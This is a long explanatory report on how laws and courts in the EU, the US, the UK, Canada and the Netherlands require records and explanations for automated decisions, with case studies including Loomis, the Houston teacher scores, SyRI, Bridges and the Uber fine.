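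Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Such processing includes extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which would normally cover credit scoring. The organisation must describe the processing, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and what it will do about them. If the risk would still be high after those measures, it must consult the regulator before going ahead. Otherwise, it does not have to share the assessment.

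### The AI Act's documents and logs

The AI Act's main record-keeping duties apply to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples.

The provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, must write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. The documentation must explain the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from, how the provider tested the system, and what human oversight the system needs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must also be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.

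The deployer, which uses the system, has less to write. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

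Some deployers also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies only to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, who could be harmed and how, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. A private company that uses AI only to sift job applications doesn't usually have to make this assessment.

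### A later start, with exceptions for older systems

The AI Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Union explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk moved to the same dates, which helps organisations argue that the right to an explanation in Article 86 does not apply until then either.

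Many systems will remain outside the rules even then. If a system is on the market before the start date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The regulation's preamble extends this exception to new copies of the same type and model. A private lender could therefore install a scoring system in 2029 that was first sold in 2027, and the duties would not apply unless the design changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those used by private lenders have no final deadline.

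A provider can also conclude that a system in a listed category is not high-risk because it does not pose a significant risk. The provider must document that assessment and enter the system in an EU database. The 2026 regulation removed the short summary of the provider's grounds from the database entry, so the public will see which exception the provider relied on but not why it thought the exception applied. The exceptions do not apply to systems that profile people, so most credit scoring should not qualify.

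### What the invented lender would have to keep

The hypothetical lender may not have to keep any records under the AI Act. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and someone at the lender could have written its one-line formula by hand.

If the lender had instead bought a machine-learning system from a supplier, the supplier's documentation would explain how the system arrived at its weights. But the two events that mattered most happened outside the system, so its automatic logs need not record them. The data transfer broke off in the lender's database before scoring began, and the head of lending raised the pass mark at a meeting. The Act also leaves open what a credit-scoring log must contain, since it sets a detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

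Six months may be too short as well. An applicant who was refused in May and complained in December might find that the lender had already deleted the log, perhaps lawfully. CK's dispute about a phone contract was still going on more than five years after she first won in court.

The split between provider and deployer also creates a practical problem. In an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an adviser who helps deployers prepare for the Act says she or he repeatedly finds the same gaps in their evidence, partly because deployers believe that keeping it is the vendor's job. This is one adviser's experience, but it matches the dispute between SafeRent and Metropolitan, in which each company said the other was responsible.

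### Canada's published assessments

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which federal departments have had to follow since April 2020, makes more of the record public. Before a department starts using an automated system to make or support a decision about someone, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the results. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, from little to very high. Departments have stricter duties at higher levels, and at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision.

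The department fills in the questionnaire itself, and its answers about safeguards can lower the system's impact level. A system that scores 54% of the maximum for impact belongs at level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the impact score, and the system drops to level II, where it may make decisions without a human.

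The directive also requires departments to explain decisions to the people affected and to secure access to a supplier's software for testing. It does not cover private companies. The government largely enforces the directive itself, and the directive gives no independent regulator the power to fine a department that ignores it.

### Who may see the records?

| Record | Who must make it | Who may see it |
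|---|---|---|
| GDPR record of processing | Organisations that process personal data, except some small ones | The data protection regulator, on request |
| GDPR impact assessment | The organisation responsible for high-risk processing | The regulator; publication is voluntary |
| AI Act technical documentation | The provider | The authority that supervises the system |
| AI Act logs | The provider and the deployer, if they control the logs | The same authority |
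| AI Act fundamental-rights assessment | Public bodies, firms providing public services, and some lenders and insurers | The authority receives the results; the public gets a summary only if the deployer is a public authority |
| Canadian impact assessment | Federal departments | Anyone |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 74* page, the AI Act requires providers to give the authorities full access to the documentation and the training and testing data that the authorities need for their work. The authorities can also obtain the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether the system complies and other tests have proved insufficient. The authority for a bank's credit-scoring system is normally the one that already supervises the bank's finances.

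Under a change the European Union made in 2026, equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights must request a company's documents through the supervising authority. They keep any powers they have under other laws to approach the company directly. The supervising authority must respond without undue delay and, where necessary, get the documents from the company.

A refused applicant appears in the table only as a member of the public, so anyone who wants an authority to investigate has to complain without seeing most of these records.

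### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results, and they must notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software.

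The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

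In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

These figures don't prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to publish its reasoning. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach, a situation the researchers called "null compliance". Employers also have a reason to interpret the law narrowly, because a poor impact ratio could help a rejected candidate who sues for discrimination.

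The city agency responsible for enforcement did little to settle the matter. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the agency had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line did not reach the right place.

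A low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers complied, because candidates who never receive a notice may not know that software was involved and so have no reason to complain.

### The UK's register

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. In a short first part, they explain to the general public what the tool does and why they use it. In a longer second part, they describe who is responsible, how the tool fits into the decision, what data it uses, and what risks they have identified. The government publishes the completed records online.

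The standard began as a voluntary scheme in 2021. In February 2024, the government made it compulsory for central departments, though through policy, not statute. In November 2024, the Guardian reported that no department had registered a tool since the change. More records followed, and the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's report *Use of AI in Government* (2025) counted 33 as of January 2025.

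Nobody has published a complete list of the tools departments use, so it is difficult to judge how many were missing. In autumn 2023, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies, and 37% said they had already deployed AI. Some of those uses would fall outside the standard, which covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. It also exempts some information, for example on national security grounds.

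The slow start was probably because departments lost nothing by publishing late. Employers' fear of lawsuits or a vague law can't explain it, because the government had written the rule for its own departments. Still, the published records let journalists and charities ask about particular systems, which they could hardly have done without knowing the systems existed.

### What record-keeping does inside organisations

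Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. They began with 400 people on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, and kept those who reported relevant experience until they had 100. The participants came from 21 countries and worked in fields such as commerce, finance and professional services.

Of the participants, 87% said their organisations automatically recorded information about their systems, and 47% said they also kept some records by hand. But the organisations kept these records mostly for their own use. Participants could choose several purposes, and 74% chose monitoring or improving the system's performance, while only 31% chose legal compliance.

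Only 11% said that anyone outside the organisation had queried or challenged its records. In Bovens's terms, most of these organisations had the material to give an account, but no forum was asking for one.

Still, 58 participants said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. One reported that colleagues "became more serious about the need for documenting what is relevant". This supports the argument that people take more care when they know somebody may read a record of what they did.

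Twenty-three participants said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. In one case, people changed large amounts of data to match their performance targets before an audit, then changed it back afterwards.

The survey does not show how often this happens. Participants described their own workplaces, most had five years' experience or less, and the tampering comes from a single account. Their systems also served many purposes, including logistics and purchasing, so the results are not specific to decisions about people. But the account shows how an audit, the only time anyone checks the records, could find them perfect when they are false.

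### Complete, useful and true

Brandes separates four properties that are easy to confuse. A decision record is complete in form if it has all the required parts, useful if its answers are specific enough for a reader to understand and challenge the decision, and true if it reports what happened. The fourth property is whether the decision was right, which a complete, useful and true record does not guarantee.

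Software can test only whether a record is complete. A person has to read it to judge whether it is useful, and an investigator needs outside evidence to check whether it is true.

A record can be technically complete and still contain almost no information. Brandes took records in a format he had designed and replaced every entry with the emptiest value the format allowed. The software accepted the result, even though all 19 fields meant to answer his ten questions were blank. A stricter check can reject blank fields, but it can't detect stock phrases. The format came with example records from five areas of work, and all five gave identical instructions for challenging a decision.

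Brandes then tested real records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict content, and to submit a version of those reasons to a public database. Brandes drew one statement from each of 25 platforms:

| What the statement should say | Statements that answered fully |
|---|---|
| Who decided | 25 of 25 |
| What restriction applied, where and for how long | 25 of 25 |
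| Which rule applied, and why the content fell under it | 7 of 25 |
| Whether someone else could work through the decision again | 0 of 25 |
| How to challenge the decision | 0 of 25 |

In the other 18 statements, the written text did not explain why the content fell under the rule. Most repeated the rule or its category, described the process, or named no rule. One platform filled the compulsory facts field with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another statement included a note that its author did not know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would work.

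The finding about challenges is weaker evidence against the platforms than the finding about reasons. The law requires platforms to include information about challenges in the statement they send to the user, but the database has no field for it. Brandes examined only the public entries, so users may have received better statements. The database does have a field for explaining why the content fell under the rule.

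The sample was also very small for a database of more than 4.7 billion statements, and 23 of the 25 sampled came from a single day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person repeated the work. The grades also depended on judgement, because seven statements gave a full reason under the original reading but only one did under a stricter reading. Brandes adopted the stricter reading partway through and reports both results.

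A lender could fill in a compulsory field in the same way, although content moderation differs from lending and platforms issue far more decisions than any bank. If the invented lender had to record on a form why it had raised its pass mark, the head of lending could write "risk management". That answer would be complete and might be true, but it wouldn't help anyone who wanted to question the change.

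### Audit as ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power described a similar problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), long before these laws existed. Auditing in Britain had spread rapidly from company accounts into hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors could rarely inspect all the work, so they inspected the organisation's systems for controlling it. An organisation could then satisfy them by having the right committees, procedures and paperwork.

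Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. The paperwork may lose its connection with the real work, which carries on much as before. Or audit requirements may take over the work, so that people spend their time on whatever is easy to document. Audits also reassure people whether or not they reveal much. When a scandal exposes their weakness, people usually respond by demanding more auditing.

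Laws on automated decisions carry the same risk. A lender could list the right groups in its fundamental-rights assessment and promise human oversight, while its loan officers accept every score within five seconds. An employer in New York could publish an accurate impact ratio for a tool that identifies suitable candidates poorly, because the audit doesn't test for that.

Power's objection applies most strongly to records of an organisation's intentions, and less to records of what a system did. A log of 10,000 loan decisions can show that officers never overruled the score, even if nobody at the lender wanted to know. Published records can also show that record-keeping has become a ritual. Brandes could find empty reasons only because the law required platforms to submit their reasons.

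### Privacy, surveillance and money

Records that help hold an organisation to account also contain information about other people. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 41% of respondents said their organisations recorded information about users. Data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. But an investigator may want data that seemed unnecessary when the organisation collected it.

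The police in South Wales ran into this conflict with a facial recognition system that deleted the images of people who did not match anyone on a watchlist. Deleting the images protected those people's privacy but made it harder to check whether the system worked equally well for everyone.

Employees lose some privacy too. Nearly half of the participants (47%) said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". A manager could use the log of how quickly loan officers accept a score to discipline an officer for taking too long over a difficult file. Staff who expect this have a reason to enter whatever looks best, which makes the records less accurate.

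Keeping records costs money for storage and staff time, and some systems produce a lot of data. Chappidi and colleagues mention mobile apps that generate gigabytes of audit records within minutes. Logging software can also create new security risks, as a serious flaw in the widely used tool Log4j did in 2021.

The European Union responded to complaints about cost by letting smaller companies submit simplified technical documentation. Deployers can also reuse parts of their data protection assessment in their fundamental rights assessment. Both changes save work, and reuse is sensible when the two laws require the same information. But a data protection assessment may not consider, for example, whether a new pass mark excludes people with irregular work, so copying from it could leave out what the fundamental rights assessment was meant to add.

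### Checking the records from outside

Organisations will find it harder to alter their records for an audit if they don't know when the auditor is coming. EU product safety law, which the AI Act builds on, lets authorities carry out unannounced inspections. For systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, the 2026 regulation also lets officials enter business premises, copy data, question staff and order a company to retain documents. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The financial supervisor would normally oversee a bank's scoring system.

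Inspectors can also compare a sample of records with raw data from somewhere else. For the invented lender, that means taking files at random and checking each payment history against the credit bureau's own copy. If a fraction p of the files contains an error and the inspector checks n files, the chance of finding at least one error is about

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the 400 applicants with a duplicate payment were among 10,000 in total, p would be 0.04, and a sample of 75 files would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one duplicate (1 − 0.96⁷⁵). The inspector would need to read fewer than 1% of the files. But if only 50 applicants were affected, the same sample would have only about a 31% chance of catching one.

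This works only if the comparison data are independent and the list of files is complete. If the lender left some refusals off the list, no sample drawn from it could reveal them. Brandes cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that records written only by the audited party cannot show that nothing is missing. The inspector could avoid this problem by starting from the bureau's list of credit checks and asking the lender for the matching decisions.

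Penalties give organisations a reason to keep proper records before anyone inspects them. New York's fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, but they can add up because each day counts separately. Under the GDPR, an organisation that fails to keep the required record or carry out an impact assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching most duties of providers and deployers, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or incomplete information. Its limits are lower for small firms.

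The AI Act's list of fines omits the fundamental-rights assessment, so for most deployers the penalty for skipping it depends on national law. Even a large fine has little effect if the authority rarely checks. If the fine for a breach is €1 million and the chance of being caught is 1%, the expected fine is €10,000, which may be less than the cost of keeping good records.

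## What have courts and regulators asked to see?

Someone who challenges an automated decision may ask for an explanation they can understand, material they can use to check the decision, or both. In SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice focused mostly on the explanation. Other courts have wanted to see data, assumptions or test results, and some have decided cases without examining the software.

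### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's results from COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe to help prison and probation staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten on three scales, and Loomis scored as high risk on all three. The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The judge still cited them when ruling out probation, and imposed a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

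In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that nobody could check the accuracy of a score whose weights Northpointe kept secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, because Loomis had the same copy of the results as the judge. It listed 21 questions and their answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times, so he could correct any wrong answers and argue that other facts made the scores unreliable.

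That would be enough for the invented loan applicant, whose file contains a duplicate entry. But a correct list of answers does not show whether the weights are sensible or the comparison is fair. A defence expert testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Wisconsin had not yet tested the tool on its own population.

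Secrecy did more damage to Loomis's argument about gender. He believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared men with other men. They could not settle this because Northpointe did not disclose its method. The court ruled against Loomis without deciding who was right, reasoning that taking gender into account makes predictions more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

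The court required no disclosure from Northpointe, but it did require reports containing COMPAS scores to include warnings for judges that the weights are secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest they may rate minority offenders too high. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The warnings may make a judge more cautious, but a judge can't tell from them how far a particular score is likely to be wrong.

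The sentence stood largely because the score had made little difference to it. At sentencing, the judge had listed the score alongside the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision. After Loomis asked for a new hearing, the judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Such a statement is hard to disprove, since nobody records how much weight a judge gives each factor.

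### Scores that nobody could recalculate

A federal court in Texas was much less tolerant of secrecy a year later. The Houston school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS, which compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. SAS then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

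Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score ÷ standard error

A teacher with an index below −2 got the lowest of five ratings. If a teacher's score is −3 and its standard error is 1.50, the index is −2.00, which earns the second-lowest rating. If the standard error were 1.49, the index would be −2.01 and the teacher would get the lowest rating. The consequences could be serious, because the district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

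In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the explanations given to teachers were not enough, because the teachers could not verify their scores. The district had given them a general description of the method, a guide to reading their results, and a list of the pupils linked to them with the share of teaching each teacher was responsible for. SAS kept the software that produced the scores secret even from the district, which admitted that it did not check the scores it received. The teachers' own expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access than any teacher would get.

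The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed when the controllers wanted them retested. The controllers knew how the laboratory worked in general and could question its director, but an appeal court held that they also needed the chance to test the results for themselves.

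The remedy offered in *Loomis*, checking one's own inputs, would not have worked in Houston because a teacher's score depended on the results of other teachers' pupils. An error in one file could change everybody's rating. The district had told teachers that it would not recalculate a score even after finding a mistake, partly because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district.

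The district also argued that the score was only one factor in a dismissal. That argument had helped defeat Loomis, but the Houston judge did not believe it. The district had made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts, set targets for removing low-scoring teachers, and sent some of them letters that gave the scores as the reason. Its own records showed how much the score mattered, even though nobody outside SAS could see how the software worked.

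The judge used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. He sided with the district on whether the method was a rational way to assess teachers, because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". He ruled before any trial, letting the teachers' claim about unfair procedure go ahead and dismissing their other claims, so no court finally decided that the district had broken the law.

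The two sides settled in October 2017 (Loewus 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the teachers' union (AFT, *Federal Suit Settlement*), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that they could not independently test or challenge. SAS did not have to disclose its secret method. The judge had taken the view that a public body should stop using a secret method for such decisions if it is incompatible with a fair procedure.

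### Choices, data and assumptions

People other than the subject of a calculation may need to check it. In the Netherlands, an environmental group challenged permits for six farms whose nitrogen emissions could damage protected peatlands. The rules required officials to use a program called AERIUS Calculator to determine how much nitrogen a farm would deposit on a protected habitat and how much extra nitrogen the permit would allow.

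The Raad van State (2017), the Netherlands' highest administrative court, was concerned that software used in government decisions can be a black box to the people affected. If they cannot tell what a result is based on, they cannot challenge it effectively, and the court cannot review it properly. It therefore held that the government must fully disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind the software, in good time and without being asked. Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, complained that legal journals had discussed the ruling at length but ignored this part.

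Suppose the software assumes that a new type of barn emits 40% less ammonia than an old one, when the real figure is 20%. An explanation of one farm's result might correctly state that the new barn lowered the result. To show that the result is wrong, the environmental group would need the 40% figure and the measurements behind it. It could then use them to challenge every permit that relied on the same assumption.

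The Raad van State referred questions about EU nature law to the Court of Justice, and in 2019 it rejected the government's nitrogen programme because the programme counted on environmental benefits that were not yet certain. The farms' permits failed for that reason, not because information about AERIUS was missing. The 2017 ruling still established that the government must publish the basis of its calculations without being asked, which matters because an outsider often doesn't know which assumption to ask about.

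In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague took a similar approach to SyRI, a system that combined data from many government agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters could adapt to them. It also did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them.

The government and the organisations that sued it disagreed about what SyRI was, including whether its techniques were more advanced than simple file comparisons. The court could not tell who was right because the government had not given it the information to check. It also could not verify that the system, which the government had used in poorer neighbourhoods, avoided discrimination. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was not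 transparent or verifiable enough.

The burden of proof can matter as much as any right to information. The dispute about gender in *Loomis* and the case in The Hague involved the same kind of factual deadlock but had opposite results. The Wisconsin defendant lost an argument that he might have been able to prove with access to the method. The Dutch government lost because it had to justify its interference with people's privacy and the court could not check its claims.

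### A rule that people can understand

Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts around the country. Some were sent to distant provinces, while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they had wanted. Teachers complained that nobody could tell them why they had been given their posts.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled for the teachers in April 2019 (decision 2270/2019). It did not object to automation, which it thought could make routine decisions faster and more impartial. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule, which both the people affected and the courts must be able to know. The ministry must disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it reaches a decision, and which data it treats as relevant. It must also explain the legal rule that the technical formula applies. The court held that the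 procedure was invalid simply because it was impossible to understand how the ministry had allocated the posts.

In December, the same court rejected commercial confidentiality as an excuse (decision 8472/2019). It said that a company supplying software for the exercise of public power must accept the transparency that comes with that power. The court also required that a human be able to check the algorithm's decision and, if necessary, overrule it.

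The Italian rulings depended on an explanation more clearly than any of the others, but much of what the court wanted disclosed goes beyond an explanation. A sentence such as "we place teachers by rank first and by preference second" would let a teacher see that the ministry had broken its own rule. The names of the software's programmers and an account of how it was developed would help to establish how the fault got into it.

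The EU's Court of Justice also asked for both, but for different people at different times. *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, concerned a directive under which EU countries screen air passengers' booking data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The software compares the data with criteria officials set in advance. Officers have to review each match themselves. This review matters because at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches.

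The authorities must make sure that passengers can understand how the criteria and the software work, so that passengers can decide whether to go to court. Passengers do not necessarily have a right to see the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure. In court, the judge must be able to examine the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the software works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk. The authorities must also document their processing, including the officers' reviews, so that others can check whether it was lawful.

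The Court went further than the other courts by barring the authorities from using machine-learning systems that change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention, because the directive requires criteria set in advance. The Court worried that it might be impossible to understand why such a system had flagged a passenger, which would make both the officer's review and the passenger's right to go to court ineffective. The ban depends on the directive's wording, so it does not extend to credit scoring or recruitment.

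### Tests that the police had not made

In August 2020, in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal in England upheld much of a complaint about how the police used live facial recognition. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought the case after the police used the system near him on two occasions. The system had not matched him with anyone on its watchlist, so there was no automated decision about him to explain.

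The police had left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. Their data protection impact assessment was defective because it wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe anyone's right to private life. Their legal duty to consider equality also required them to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and they had not done so.

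The manufacturer would not reveal details of the data it used to train the software. The court thought this might be understandable, but it did not excuse the police, because a public authority has to satisfy itself about possible bias and cannot leave that to a supplier. The judges ruled against the police for failing to check for bias, without finding that the software was biased.

This ruling depended on policies, an impact assessment and missing tests, so an explanation of an individual match would have added nothing. An entry of "none" under test results, as in the invented lender's change log, would be damaging evidence in a similar case. But the equality duty in *Bridges* applies to bodies that carry out public functions, so it would not normally bind a private lender.

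### The Uber drivers' complaint

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for two breaches of the GDPR. One concerned how Uber's process ran, and the other concerned what Uber told its drivers.

According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The drivers objected, among other things, to how Uber informed them and to automated decisions to disconnect them from the platform. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

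Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them. As Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, it suspended drivers it flagged for making unnecessary detours to increase the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The Dutch regulator found that Uber also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022.

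The authority concluded that these decisions were solely automated because, according to CNIL, there was no human intervention. They also affected drivers significantly, since blocked drivers could not earn anything through Uber. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said in a statement, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*).

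The breach was that nobody looked at a driver's case before the driver lost their income, whether or not the driver had really made a detour. Uber could not have cured this with a better explanation, even one that gave every driver a map of the route, the expected fare and the rule that triggered the suspension.

The other breach was Uber's failure to tell drivers enough about automated decision-making. The EDPB's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, places this breach under Article 13 of the GDPR, so the finding is about general information given in advance. It does not establish what Uber should have told an individual driver after a suspension, which is the kind of explanation CK wanted from Dun & Bradstreet.

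| | Automated decisions | Information for drivers |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority found | Software deactivated drivers without human intervention | Uber told drivers too little about automated decision-making |
| GDPR article | 22 | 13 |
| What the finding depended on | How the process ran | What drivers were told |
| Records that would help to test it | Logs showing who reviewed a case, when, and what they could change | Dated copies of the notices and guidance that drivers received |

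In December 2023, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined Uber €10 million over transparency, in another decision that arose from the French drivers' complaint. It found, among other faults, that Uber offered drivers its guidance notes only in English (*Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber*, 2023). A driver who read only French could hardly use them to challenge a decision.

### Uber's appeal

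Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. According to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), the company says that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that Uber now provides human reviews and a way to appeal. The authority agrees that the breaches have stopped, which may affect the size of the fine but does not address what happened between 2018 and 2022.

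A more important disagreement is over whether Uber ever automated permanent deactivations. Sterling reports that Uber said it had never automated these decisions. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports that Uber says it no longer makes them by automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. Uber also argues that few people were affected, because it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

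Good records could settle much of this. Uber would need to show who made the decision about each of the 126 drivers, when they made it, and what material they looked at. It would also need to show whether employees ever decided differently from the software. If employees really reviewed these cases, the records would be Uber's best defence. Without them, Uber would have to rely on its written policies or on what employees remember from several years ago.

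In April 2021, a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to reinstate drivers because the company had dismissed them by solely automated means, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not offered a defence, so this default judgment is weak evidence of how the company worked. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard both sides in another drivers' case. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the suspected frauds, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

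The Dutch authority takes a similar view in draft guidance from March 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, it wants reviewers to have real power to overrule an algorithm and to use that power when necessary. A log that records only that somebody clicked "confirm" would not be enough to prove that a reviewer had this power or used it when needed.

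The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far, but well below the maximum of 4% of worldwide turnover, or about €1.78 billion on Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. The authority's summary gives a single amount for both breaches, so readers can't tell how much of the fine was for poor information. The drivers receive none of the money, but Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain data from Uber, is preparing a class action for compensation.

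### When a human made the decision

The Uber case depended on whether a human took part in the decision. In a Canadian case, the court inquired no further into the software because a human had taken part. Haghshenas, an Iranian businessman, had applied for a work permit to start a business installing elevators. An immigration officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada at the end of his stay and refused the application. The officer had used Chinook, a tool the immigration department built to display and process applications in bulk.

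Haghshenas argued that the decision could not be reasonable or fair until the department explained how the software affected it. The Federal Court dismissed the case in 2023. It accepted that software had assembled material for the decision, but an officer had made the decision, and the court's task was to judge whether the result was reasonable and the procedure fair. The judge wrote that setting the decision aside because of the software would "elevate process over substance".

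This approach is defensible because the officer gave reasons that the court could assess against the application. Haghshenas had not proved that Chinook changed the outcome, and the immigration department denies that Chinook makes or recommends decisions. If courts suspended every decision prepared with software, they would have to suspend most decisions.

But an officer's reasons reveal little about what the software left out. If a tool displays only part of a file, the officer may write sensible reasons about that part without ever seeing the document that would have changed their mind. To discover this, the court would need to know what was on the officer's screen, which is among the things Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to record. The applicant needs evidence of the software's influence to persuade the court to look, but the department holds that evidence.

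Humans formally decided who kept their jobs in the Houston district, but the judge still examined how the district used its scores. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice similarly asked how heavily lenders relied on a score. Neither court treated a human signature as proof that the human had made the decision.

### What the rulings have in common

| Court or regulator | An account people can follow? | Material that others can check? | What decided the case |
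|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Supreme Court, Loomis | Not of the score, but the judge must give independent reasons | Only the inputs | The score had little or no weight in the sentence |
| US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Houston teachers | A general one was not enough | Yes | Teachers could not verify their scores; the ruling was not final |
| Raad van State, AERIUS | Yes, of choices and assumptions | Yes | The permits turned on nature law |
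| Italian Council of State, teachers' posts | Yes | Yes, at least for the court | Nobody could understand how the ministry had allocated the posts |
| District Court of The Hague, SyRI | Yes | Yes | The state had not justified its interference with privacy |
| English Court of Appeal, Bridges | Not at issue | Yes, by the police themselves | Unclear limits, a faulty assessment and missing checks for bias |
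| EU Court of Justice, Ligue des droits humains | Yes | Yes, mainly in court | The directive was valid if countries applied it within strict limits |
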